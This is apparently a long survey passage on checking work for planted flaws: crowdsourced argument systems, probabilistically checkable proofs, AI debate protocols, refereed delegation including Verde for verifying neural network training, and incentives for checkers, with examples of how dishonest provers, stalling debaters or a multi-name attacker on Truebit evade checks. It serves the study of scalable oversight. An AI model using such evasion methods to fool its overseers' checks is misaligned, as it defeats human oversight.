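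In MicroTalk, a worker first answers alone. The first worker to give each answer also writes a justification for it. Anyone who answers differently sees the opposing argument and may switch. In a preliminary experiment that used only ten of the sentences and asked everyone for a justification, accuracy was 59% among workers who only answered and 71% among those who also justified their answers and read a counterargument. More than half of the gain came before workers read the counterargument, since those who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time.

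Bad arguments persuaded people too. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. When Drapeau and colleagues wrote the counterarguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the proportion of changes from wrong to right was about the same. They therefore kept only workers whose own justifications scored high on a test of prose complexity. These workers were right 63% of the time before reading a counterargument and 78% afterwards.

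A simulation compared whole systems at equal cost, using the recorded answers in place of newly hired workers and a budget of up to $1.20 per question. MicroTalk with the filtered workers reached 84% accuracy, EM without arguments 64% and a simple majority vote 58%. The majority vote stopped improving after the first three or four workers.

That is a large improvement, but the correct answer to all 20 questions was "true". The experiment therefore shows only that arguments can persuade workers to accept true claims that most of them initially reject. It doesn't test whether arguments can expose a false claim that most workers wrongly accept, which a challenger has to do when an answer contains a planted flaw.

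*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg et al., 2019) replaced the single written counterargument with a live chat. The software pairs two workers who disagree, and they argue until they agree or one gives up. It then matches them with new partners, so a minority view can spread through the group. In pilot tests, filtering workers by the complexity of their prose had not improved quality, so the researchers selected them with a tutorial and quiz on the task instead. They also trained workers to recognize good arguments, because many arguments in the pilots had been unproductive.

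On the same 20 sentences and three new ones, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with Cicero and by 6.8 with a version of MicroTalk, though the groups were small (38 and 12 workers). A second experiment used a word puzzle based on the game Codenames, in which players look for a word related to at least one positive clue but to no negative clue. With "suit" and "tie" as positive clues and "corporation" and "speed" as negative ones, "card" is right, while "business" and "knot" are wrong because each also relates to a negative clue. Accuracy among 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. They discussed only seven questions, with a series of partners, so a correct answer found by one worker could reach nearly everyone. A good explanation of such a puzzle is also easy to verify, which makes r high.

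Each chat took an average of 225 seconds of worker time on the sentence task, compared with 14 seconds for reading and answering a written counterargument. Even allowing for the extra time, Chen and colleagues put Cicero's accuracy about five points above MicroTalk's when the workers' answers were combined.

Both systems start an argument only when two workers disagree. If each worker has a 10% chance of noticing a certain error, at least one worker in a group of five will notice it 41% of the time. Otherwise the error goes through without discussion. A dissenter may also fail to convince anyone, and some questions have no answer that everyone would accept. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) object that earlier studies, including MicroTalk, assumed that every disagreement can be resolved.

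The workers in these experiments also had no reason to defend an answer they had stopped believing. MicroTalk promised workers a bonus if their answer was correct after they reconsidered it, and workers in the Codenames experiment earned an extra 25 cents for ending a discussion with the correct answer. Someone who had planted a wrong answer would want to keep defending it.

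## Probabilistically checkable proofs

The random checks described so far leave the work as its author wrote it, so a single flaw stays in one place. In 1992, complexity theorists found a way to rewrite a proof so that one error affects a large share of it. A judge who reads a few random bits of the rewritten proof then has a good chance of catching the error.

### Adding up random equations

Suppose an answer is a list of bits (zeros and ones) that should satisfy 400 equations modulo 2, where an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1. For example, the equation u1 + u4 + u7 = 1 means that an odd number of those three bits are ones. If the answer fails only one equation, a judge who tests one at random has a 1 in 400 chance of catching the failure.

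The judge can do much better by tossing a coin for each equation and adding together all those that come up heads, left sides with left sides and right sides with right sides. This gives one new equation. If the sum leaves out the failed equation, the answer satisfies the new one. If the sum includes it, the two sides differ by 1. Each happens half the time, so one random sum exposes the error with probability 1/2, and ten independent sums all miss it with probability

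(1/2)^10 = 1/1024.

Five sums catch the error 97% of the time, whereas a judge who checked equations individually would need 380 checks to reach 95%.

When the answer fails several equations, two errors in the same sum cancel out, but the probability of catching a problem is still exactly 1/2. Suppose the coin for one of the failed equations is tossed last. Whatever the other coins show, this toss decides whether the sum includes an odd or even number of failed equations, and the sum comes out wrong only when that number is odd. Arora and Barak call this the random subsum principle in *Computational Complexity*.

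So far the judge has saved no reading. A sum of about 200 equations typically involves around half the bits of the answer, and the judge has to read all of those bits to evaluate the sum.

### A table of every sum

The prover, complexity theorists' term for the author of a proof, can do the adding in advance by writing a table of each subset of the answer's bits and its sum modulo 2. For the three-bit answer 1, 0, 1, the table has eight entries.

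| Bits added | none | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 3rd | 2nd, 3rd | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The judge knows the 400 equations and can combine a random selection of them without looking at the answer. The left side of the combined equation is the sum of some subset of the answer's bits, so the judge looks up the entry for that subset and compares it with the right side. Ten tests take ten lookups regardless of the answer's length.

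The table works because each bit of the answer affects many entries. Changing the second bit from 0 to 1 changes the four entries that include it, and any two different answers produce tables that differ in exactly half their entries.

A computer can easily solve equations like these without a prover's help, so Arora and Barak use harder ones, in which bits are multiplied in pairs. In one example, five bits must satisfy

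- u1u2 + u3u4 + u1u5 = 1
- u2u3 + u1u4 = 0
- u1u4 + u3u5 + u3u4 = 1.

Setting all five bits to 1 satisfies all three equations. If the prover changes the last bit to 0, the first and third equations fail. The two errors cancel when those equations are added together, but four of the eight possible sums still fail.

Systems of this kind can express every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The prover now needs a second table, containing the sums of all subsets of the products. To check that both tables come from the same answer, the judge draws two random subsets of bits, multiplies their entries in the first table and compares the result with the matching entry in the second. If the tables don't match, each test reveals the mismatch at least a quarter of the time,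 and ten tests reveal it at least 94% of the time.

### Testing whether the table is honest

A dishonest prover can work out what the judge would accept in each entry of the table and write that, without deriving the table from any answer. Walfish and Blumberg give a simple example in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. If the judge looks up one value at random and accepts when it is zero, the prover can send a string of zeros.

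The judge therefore needs evidence that the table comes from a single answer. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test for this in 1990. The judge draws two random subsets of bits, A and B, and looks up the entries for A, for B and for the set of bits that belong to exactly one of them. Any bit in both subsets counts twice, which cancels out modulo 2, so in an honest table the first two entries always add up to the third. In the table above, the entries for "1st, 2nd" and "2nd, 3rd" are both 1, and they add up to 0 modulo 2, which is the entry for "1st, 3rd".

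This is called a linearity test, because honest tables are exactly the linear functions of the chosen subset. If a table passes with probability ρ above 1/2, it agrees with some honest table in at least a fraction ρ of its entries. A table that differs from every honest one in more than 0.1% of its entries therefore fails each test with probability above 0.1%. About 3,000 tests, or 9,000 lookups, give a 95% chance of exposing it. That is far more work than reading 400 equations, but the number of lookups would be the same for 400 million equations.

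Like other random checks, the linearity test will almost never detect a handful of false entries, so a prover could falsify just the entries that the judge needs for the sums. For this reason, the judge never reads those entries directly. To find the value for subset A, the judge draws a random subset B, looks up the entries for B and for the set of bits in exactly one of A and B, and adds the two values. Each lookup, on its own, lands on a uniformly random entry, so if at most 0.1% of the table is false, the result is right at least 99.8% of the time, even when the entry for A is false.

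These checks can catch a dishonest prover whatever table it writes. If the table is far from every honest one, it probably fails the linearity test. If it is close to an honest one, it commits the prover to a particular answer. When the equations have no solution, that answer fails at least one of them, and a random sum of the equations exposes the failure half the time. With the numbers of tests that Arora and Barak choose, the judge accepts a false claim at most 80% of the time. Running the full set of tests fourteen times reduces this to under 5%.

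### The PCP theorem

The tables are far too long to be practical. For an answer of n bits, the first has 2^n entries and the second has 2^(n²). For five bits, that is 32 and about 34 million entries. For 100 bits, the number of entries in the second table has more than 3,000 digits.

The PCP theorem, where PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, achieves the same effect with a proof of polynomial length. In symbols, it is

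NP = PCP(log n, 1).

Written out, a problem belongs to NP exactly when it has a polynomial-time judge that tosses O(log n) coins for an input of length n, reads O(1) bits of the proof and satisfies two conditions:

- If the claim is true, some proof makes the judge accept with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, the judge accepts every proof with probability at most 1/2.

O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, and O(1) means at most a constant. The judge uses only the input and the coin tosses to choose which bits of the proof to read, before seeing any of it. The 1/2 is the soundness error, the highest chance that the judge accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Ten repetitions with fresh coin tosses reduce it to 1/1024, and the judge still always accepts a correct proof.

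The limit on coins keeps the proof short. A judge who tosses r coins has at most 2^r possible sets of bits to read, so the proof can leave out any bit that is in none of them. The random sums use one coin for each of the 400 equations, which allows 2^400 different sums. With c × log₂ n coins, for some constant c, there are only n^c possibilities.

An equivalent form of the theorem is closer to an ordinary spot-check. Any problem in NP can be translated into a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions on the proof's bits holds. With the standard translation, a proof of a false claim may violate only a tiny share of the clauses, so random checks would probably miss the violations. The PCP theorem provides a translation in which every proof of a false claim violates at least a fixed share of the clauses.

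In a stronger version by Håstad, this share is nearly one in eight. That is about the best possible, because random bits satisfy seven clauses in eight on average. A judge who checks 23 random clauses, reading 69 bits in all, has a 95% chance of catching a false claim. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the length of the original proof.

The theorem also covers mathematics written in a formal system, since "this statement has a proof of at most n symbols" is a claim in NP. Arora and Barak recall a newspaper headline about the discovery, "New shortcut found for long math proofs!" The shortcut helps only the judge, because the prover has to write a longer proof.

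### What the prover pays

Later constructions lengthen the proof only modestly. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* cites one by Dinur in which the judge tosses only slightly more than log₂ n coins, so the encoded proof is longer than the original by a factor of some power of log n.

The prover also has to do much more computation. According to Walfish and Blumberg, following the original theory literally would have taken thousands of years and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. By their 2015 survey, researchers had built working systems, some a trillion times faster than the naive versions, but producing a proof still generally took several orders of magnitude more computation than running the program. One system reduced the overhead to a factor of 10 to 100 for certain restricted kinds of program.

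The judge did not always save time either. In Walfish and Blumberg's comparison, multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices directly took 3.5 milliseconds, while the fastest systems needed about 10 milliseconds to check a proof of the result. Checking was faster in several systems than multiplying with exact arithmetic, which took 103 milliseconds, but some systems needed so much setup that they saved time only after thousands of multiplications. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys" but expected rapid progress.

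As in any spot-check, the prover must commit to the whole proof first, which is difficult when the proof is a table too large to write out. Walfish and Blumberg describe three solutions:

- The judge asks questions in rounds, and each answer limits what the prover can consistently say later.
- The prover makes a cryptographic commitment to the table without writing it out.
- The judge encrypts the questions, so that the prover answers without knowing which entries they concern.

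### Debates that a judge samples

Some claims have no known short proof. For example, proving that a player can force a win in a game requires giving a reply to every move the opponent might make. Many such problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. In a typical example, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the question is whether the first player can make the formula true whatever the second does.

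Two debaters can settle such a question by playing the game in front of a judge. Drucker credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when a polynomial-time judge reads the whole debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that this still holds when the judge flips only O(log n) coins and reads only O(1) bits of the debate. They compare the judge to a busy voter who hears a few random sound bites. The defender of a true claim can make the judge accept with certainty, and the opponent of a false claim can keep the probability of acceptance to at most 1/2.

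Condon and colleagues make the debaters repeat themselves, because sampling a few moves of an ordinary game could miss a single bad move that decides the outcome. A challenge is a sequence of moves. In each round, a debater records replies to all of the opponent's earlier valid challenges and may extend the game with a new challenge. An honest debater follows one fixed strategy, so each new record contains all of that debater's earlier ones.

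The judge first reads the last record from each side. If the two records share a complete game, the judge can see who won. A defender with a false claim must therefore stall so that the shared game never finishes. To catch this, the judge also reads one of the defender's earlier rounds, chosen at random, and the opponent's round just before it.

A dishonest defender's round can pass this inspection only if it carries the shared game further than any of the defender's valid earlier rounds did. In an unfinished game of n moves, this can happen at most n − 1 times. In a debate of g rounds, the judge has (g − 3)/2 rounds to choose from, so a dishonest defender escapes with probability at most

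2(n − 1)/(g − 3).

For a game of 100 moves, a debate of 403 rounds keeps this just under 50%, and one of 4,003 rounds keeps it just under 5%. The judge reads only four rounds in either case.

A round may still be long. So that the judge needs to read only a few bits, the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each move over many bits. At the end, the defender adds probabilistically checkable proofs showing either that the judge would have accepted after reading the chosen rounds in full or that the opponent encoded a move badly.

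This repetition makes the debate much longer. Drucker estimates that the growth is at least cubic, and gives a construction in which the length is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that judges the original debate. He replaces the repetition with a way of encoding conversations that survives transmission errors. The goal is what he calls a stable debate, in which the opponent of a false claim can ensure that at least a fixed fraction of the transcript's bits would have to change for the judge to accept. In an ordinary debate, changing a single bit may reverse the verdict, and a few random checks would probably miss that bit.

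### A debater who moves at random

In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues later proved that debates still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when the opponent chooses every move at random and the judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits. This might suggest that a random challenger is as good as an expert one.

The random opponent succeeds only because of how the debaters encode the claim. The proof builds on an earlier theorem, IP = PSPACE, whose proof has the prover and judge translate a logical formula into algebra. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The formula then has a value even when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 5 or 7.

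These additional values make lies easy to detect. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points. If the arithmetic is modulo the prime 1,009 and the prover gives a false polynomial, it will differ from the true one at a random point at least 99% of the time. When they differ, the false claim about the formula becomes a false claim about a simpler one. After enough rounds, the judge can evaluate what is left directly.

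In the original game, a random opponent would be nearly useless. Suppose the defender's strategy has a single weakness, and exploiting it requires the one right reply out of 400 on three successive moves. A random opponent would find all three once in 64 million games. After the translation into algebra, nearly every random choice exposes a false claim.

An ordinary long answer has no such encoding, so a challenger who picks segments at random does no better than a random spot-check.

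### An opponent instead of an encoding

A skilled opponent can make the encoding unnecessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a debate about a computation carried out by a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this takes

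log₂ s + 3

bits. With about a million gates (2^20), the judge reads 23 bits. Bisection is another way to narrow such a dispute to one step, but takes several rounds.

The table compares three ways of checking such a computation when one gate is wrong.

| Method | What the judge reads | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of the plain record | 23 gates (69 bits) | 0.002% |
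| Random checks of an encoded proof (Håstad's version) | 23 clauses (69 bits) | 95% |
| Chosen challenge to the plain record | 1 gate (23 bits) | 100% if q = 1 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the error (q = 1). They list the case of weaker debaters as an open problem.

They also prove that letting the judge toss coins saves little reading. If the correct verdict depends on every one of n input bits, a randomized judge with an error rate of at most 1/3 must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, which is 17 for a million input bits. A judge that reads only a few bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, can reach only a limited number of positions. If most of the input is out of reach, the judge will often miss a change that reverses the correct verdict.

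This doesn't contradict the 1995 result, because Condon and colleagues count only the bits their judge reads from the debate, not those it reads from the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count both, which is more realistic when the input, such as a large collection of documents, is itself too long for the judge to read.

### Why the encoding does not carry over to prose

A probabilistically checkable proof requires a claim that a computer could check, given enough time. In Walfish and Blumberg's version, the claim is that a given program produces a given output when run on a given input. The judge has to know the program and the input, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A claim that a historical argument is convincing, or that a research report treats its evidence fairly, doesn't specify such a program.

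Asking a careful person whether a step is sound can't replace the missing program, because the encoding needs a formula for the check, not only the person's answers. An "and" gate can be encoded as x × y because its rule is known, and that formula can be evaluated at values other than 0 and 1, such as 5 and 7. A person can say whether a paragraph supports its conclusion, but nobody has a formula for that judgment, and the person can't say what the verdict would be if one letter of the paragraph had the value 7.

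The random sums fail for the same reason. Suppose a segment of a report counts as correct if a careful reader would accept it, and the reader would reject exactly one of the report's 400 segments. The prover could write down 400 favorable verdicts and correctly compute the table of their sums. The table would pass every test because the prover's list is consistent with itself, even though one verdict differs from the reader's. The judge can discover this only by asking the reader about that segment, so the chance of finding it with one random question is back to 1/400.

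Complexity theorists model such a reader as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) treat human judgment this way in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and look for debate protocols that ask it few questions. A result relativizes if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle.

IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when the prover, the judge and the machine they are compared with can all query the same oracle. If the oracle's answers are random but fixed, a coin-tossing judge questioning a single prover can no longer settle every problem that a machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle could solve. The algebraic translation used in the proof would require the oracle's answers at points where the oracle is not defined.

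Debate between two opponents does relativize when the judge reads the whole debate. The debaters make ordinary moves, and the judge consults the oracle only about the final position. Human judgment can serve as the oracle in such a debate, but the protocol then needs an opponent who makes the right moves, and random choices are no longer enough.

Some debate protocols go well beyond PSPACE by having the debaters prepare enormous objects and show the judge only small parts of them. A reader of a post about relativization worried that a dishonest debater could use such a protocol to keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the judge's work is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the input's length, and that when two debaters compete, a dishonest one can't force an honest one to do significantly more work. This answers the worry about running time, but the debaters still have to find each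 other's errors.

It is less certain that every useful encoding must fail for human judges. The requirement that a protocol relativize is a rule of thumb, and someone may find a way around it. Replacing the person with a language model would remove one obstacle, since a model is a program whose computation the prover could encode. But the proof would show only that the model accepts the step. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, the proof would confirm its mistaken verdict, so the recognition probability r would be no higher than before.

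## Disputes over long computations

When an answer is the result of running a program, a judge can check a step by carrying it out. The recognition probability r is then 1, and the judge never flags a correct step. Whether the judge catches a cheat depends only on how the step is chosen. One simple protocol works whether a coin or an opponent picks the step, so it allows a direct comparison of random checks and chosen challenges.

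### Halving the computation

Suppose a program takes T steps. The computer's state after each step is the full contents of its memory. The prover and the judge agree on the starting state, and the prover claims a final state. The judge can carry out one step but not the whole program.

*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) starts from a protocol in which the prover states what the memory contained halfway through a computation of T steps. This splits the claim into two smaller ones, about the steps before and after the midpoint. The judge picks one half, the prover states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After log₂ T rounds of this bisection, one step remains, and the judge carries it out.

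Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The correct result is 256, but the prover claims 272. If the prover gives the correct midpoint, 16, the first half is true and the second is false, since four more doublings lead to 256. If the prover says 17, the second half is true, since 17 × 16 = 272, but the first is false. No midpoint makes both halves true, because then the whole claim would be true. But the prover can always make only one half false and can choose which.

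A judge who chooses by coin toss picks the false half with probability 1/2. If the prover has said 17 and the coin selects the second half, the remaining claim is that four doublings turn 17 into 272. This is true, so the prover can answer every later question truthfully and pass the final check. After one wrong pick, the judge can no longer find the error, because the protocol never returns to the half it dropped.

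The coin therefore has to pick the false half in every round. For T = 2^20, about a million steps, there are 20 rounds, and the judge catches the cheat with probability

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576 = 1/T.

Checking one of the million steps at random would have the same chance of finding a single bad step. To catch the cheat 95% of the time, the judge would have to run the protocol about 3.1 million times, which is three times the number of steps in the program.

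An opponent who has run the program can pick the half instead. The opponent compares the stated midpoint with its own record. If they differ, it picks the first half, and if they match, it picks the second. Either way, the chosen half begins with a state that both sides accept and ends with one that they dispute. In the doubling example, the opponent sees 17 instead of 16 and picks the first half. If the prover then gives the correct numbers, 4 after two doublings and 8 after three, the opponent picks the second half each time. The judge doubles 8, gets 16 instead of 17, and rejects the claim.

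If each round halves the disputed part of a million-step computation, a single step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge checks it. A cheating prover is caught whichever midpoints it gives. An honest prover is safe from a baseless challenge, because the dispute ends at a step that the judge finds to be correct.

| Who picks the half (T = 2^20) | Chance of picking the false half in one round | Chance of catching the cheat after 20 rounds |
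|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 0.0001% |
| A poor opponent | 90% | 12% |
| A good opponent | 99% | 82% |
| An opponent who has run the program | 100% | 100% |

The middle rows assume that the opponent's mistakes are independent and that the prover confines the lie to one half in each round. Small error rates add up over 20 rounds, so an opponent needs 99.7% accuracy per round to catch 95% of cheats. A computer that has run the same program can easily reach that accuracy, but some debate protocols apply the same halving to questions that only human judgment can settle.

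Randomness can still work if the claim is encoded first, as in the debates where an opponent moving at random exposed nearly every lie. Rothblum's own protocol also needs no opponent. The prover states many midpoints at once, and the judge narrows them down in a way that very probably keeps a false claim false. This takes more rounds and more work from the prover than simple halving. The protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, and only if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

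### Refereed delegation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, in which a client buys a computation from several servers it doesn't trust and uses them as opponents to check one another. The client sends them all the same program and accepts the result if they agree. If two disagree, the client acts as referee and finds the first step at which their records differ. At least one of the two must have carried out that step wrongly, and the client drops any server that did.

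An honest server never loses such a dispute, so the client gets the right answer if at least one server is honest. With five servers, refereed delegation still works when four agree on the same false result, whereas a majority vote fails when three do. If all five are dishonest, the client will accept a wrong answer. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial clouds.

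The method has three requirements. First, steps must be reproducible, so that two honest servers starting from the same state always reach the same next state. Otherwise, the client may find a difference between them and drop one.

Servers must also commit to their intermediate states. Sending full states would be slow, since 20 midpoints of a computer with one gigabyte of memory come to 20 gigabytes, so the servers send a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of each, or 640 bytes in total. They usually build each fingerprint as a Merkle tree. The server divides the memory into blocks, takes a fingerprint of each block, then of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats until one remains. To prove what one block contained, the server reveals that block and the fingerprints that link it to the top, about 20 of them for a million blocks. The referee can then carry out the disputed step without seeing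 the rest of the memory.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations that uses the same technique. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that the referee could reach the wrong verdict if a cheat found two different memories with the same fingerprint, though standard fingerprints make that extremely hard. Truebit also shortens disputes by having the prover commit to several states per round. With 32 states per round, a dispute over a million steps takes four rounds instead of 20. A party that doesn't answer in time loses.

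The third requirement is a challenger able to redo the work, with the program, all the inputs and about as much computing power as the prover. A chosen challenge thus spares the judge nearly all the effort, but the challenger has to repeat the computation, so the client normally pays for every computation at least twice.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the idea to a case where each check is an expensive experiment. A researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, and testing a prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. Using only randomly chosen tests, the researcher would need at least a million of them to compare the models' error rates to within one in a million.

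A researcher with two competing provers needs only one experiment. The researcher first needs a fair sample of the cases on which the models disagree. To certify that the sample is fair, one prover states a total over all possible inputs and the totals for two halves of them. The other prover names a half with a false total, and they repeat the process on that half until one input remains, which the researcher looks up. Both provers then report what they claim are the correct answers for the sample, and the researcher runs an experiment only where their reports differ. However, the provers may have to examine all 2^d possible inputs, where d is the number of bits in an input.

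### Training a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning. A client gives the same training job to two companies, either of which might skip part of the work or plant a backdoor. If the finished models differ, the referee first looks for the training step where the two runs diverged.

Fingerprinting a Llama model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would be slow. Instead, the trainers save a limited number of checkpoints and send the referee all the fingerprints at once. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the fingerprints differ, and the trainers rerun only the steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds narrow a million steps down to one, and each trainer repeats about 1% of the run. With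 20 checkpoints, each repeats less than 6%. For the eight-billion-parameter model, 20 sets of weights take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 sets a few terabytes. Saving the optimizer's state as well would triple that.

The referee then looks for the first operation within the disputed step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the trainers differ. If they disagree about which operation the program called for or where its inputs came from, the referee can resolve the dispute using the client's specification and the fingerprints. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee repeats that one operation. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

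None of this works if honest trainers get different results, which they often do. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but any difference changes the fingerprint completely. SciCheck tolerates small differences, which is how it missed a partly faked stretch of training.

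Arun and colleagues instead wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. To multiply two matrices, the GPU still computes many entries of the result at once, but adds the terms of each entry one after another. The table shows how much longer programs took with RepOps than with the standard software.

| Model and GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|
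| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion), T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion), A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion), A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two trainers training the one-billion-parameter model on A100s together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run, and about 9.5 times as much on the smaller T4s. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of correct training would take far more, at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

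RepOps currently works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers. Fixing the order in which GPUs combine their results should make RepOps work on many GPUs, but nobody has yet shown how much overhead this would add. Verde also depends on at least one trainer being honest and leaves open how to pay trainers to ensure this.

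### Why challengers stop looking

Teutsch and Reitwießner doubt that even one person will keep checking without pay in a large public system. They point to miners, the computers that add new transactions to a blockchain (a shared public ledger such as Bitcoin's). Miners are supposed to check each other's work for free, but the time this takes puts them behind in the race to earn the next reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this conflict, known as the verifier's dilemma, for a split in the Bitcoin ledger on July 4, 2015, that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

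Paying challengers for the errors they find doesn't ensure that they keep checking. If they check everything, cheating is unprofitable and nobody cheats. But then challengers find nothing and earn nothing, so they stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) models this problem in optimistic rollups, services that process transactions outside a blockchain and post the results to it. The results stand unless somebody proves them wrong during a challenge period. Having several challengers may not help, because each may leave the work to the others, as *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out.

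A small game shows where the two sides settle. A cheat gains U from a false claim that nobody checks, but forfeits a deposit B to the checker if somebody does. Checking costs C, and a checker who lets a false claim through loses P. If the checker checks with probability a, the cheat can expect (1 − a)U − aB, which is zero when

a = U/(U + B).

If a share s of claims is false, checking brings in sB − C on average and not checking brings in −sP. These are equal when

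s = C/(B + P).

At these values neither side gains by changing its behavior. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) points out the surprising consequence that a larger reward makes the checker less likely to check. The reward comes out of the cheat's deposit, so a larger reward itself deters cheating, and less checking is needed.

Suppose U is $1 million, C is $10, and B and P are both $10,000. The checker checks 99% of claims, one claim in 2,000 is false, and one in 202,000 is both false and unchecked. If the reward B rises to $100,000, fewer claims are false, but the checker checks only 91% of claims, so false, unchecked claims become more common, at one in 121,000. If the penalty P rises to $100,000 instead, the checker still checks 99% of claims, and only one in about 1.1 million is false and unchecked. Raising the penalty for a negligent checker therefore works better here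 than raising the reward for a successful one.

But the penalty P applies only when a false claim gets through and somebody notices later. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), constant checking requires rewarding the work or punishing idleness, whether or not there is anything to find. The paper cites Arbitrum, a rollup that uses attention challenges to penalize validators (its checkers) who haven't done the work, and Truebit, which plants errors for checkers to find.

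*Looking for Attention* proposes a version of the first design in which validators must answer tests that come at random times and lose money if they are wrong or late. If one claim in 100 is tested and checking costs $10, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. Passing a test shows that a validator did the computation, but not that it would bother to challenge a false result.

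### Deliberate errors

Truebit pays people for finding errors, and it ensures that there are some to find by requiring a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000. Without these deliberate errors, people would have no reason to start checking unless they expected to find a mistake. Paying them just to check would give them no reason to check properly.

For each task, the prover prepares a correct answer and a wrong one and commits to fingerprints of both. A random value determines which answer the prover must submit. This value combines a secret number that the prover committed to earlier with a public number that appears only after the answers are fixed. Checkers see only the fingerprint of the submitted answer and cannot tell whether it is a planted error without doing the computation. In crowdsourcing, by contrast, workers can recognize test questions that come up too often. After the challenge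 period ends, the prover reveals the secret number. If the error was planted, the successful challenger wins a jackpot, and the customer still gets the correct answer.

If checking costs $10, the jackpot must be at least $10,000 for a lone checker to break even. A larger jackpot makes it worthwhile to check every task, and cheating then stops being profitable. If k challengers report the same error, each gets

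J/2^(k − 1),

where J is the full jackpot. This prevents anyone from multiplying the prize by challenging under several names. Two names together earn J, the same as one, and three earn only three quarters of J.

Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how an attacker could use this rule to drive away honest checkers. The attacker checks tasks until a deliberate error comes up, then challenges it using a hundred different names. That reduces the jackpot to almost nothing, and the honest checkers who found the same error go unpaid. Once enough of them have given up, the attacker submits a false answer that nobody checks.

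As a defense, Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that checkers pick tasks at random and decide whether to stay by comparing the number of checkers with the amount of work available. If there are five honest checkers per task, the chance that none of them picks a particular task is about e^(−5), or 0.7%. An attacker who submits one false answer then has a 99.3% chance of losing the deposit, which is a deterrent unless the false answer is worth more than about 147 times the deposit. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that no penalty can deter every attack, because the system cannot measure what a false answer is worth to somebody outside it.

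Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of a task's cost, or $50 to $500 on a $10 computation, to fund the jackpots and enough checkers to make the system safe. They expect that only experience will show the right rate, partly because people may dislike income that arrives so rarely. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, also object that Truebit's participants would still do best to shirk occasionally and submit random answers. They give no calculation, and it is unclear whether the objection would hold if the jackpot were large enough.

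### Paying providers to expose each other

Kong and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no planted errors. Two providers, Alice and Bob, run the same program and separately commit to the result and a fingerprint of the whole computation. If their reports match, each receives the cost of the work plus a small profit. If the reports differ, the client finds the first difference between the two computations. The winner receives about twice the normal payment, and the loser gets nothing.

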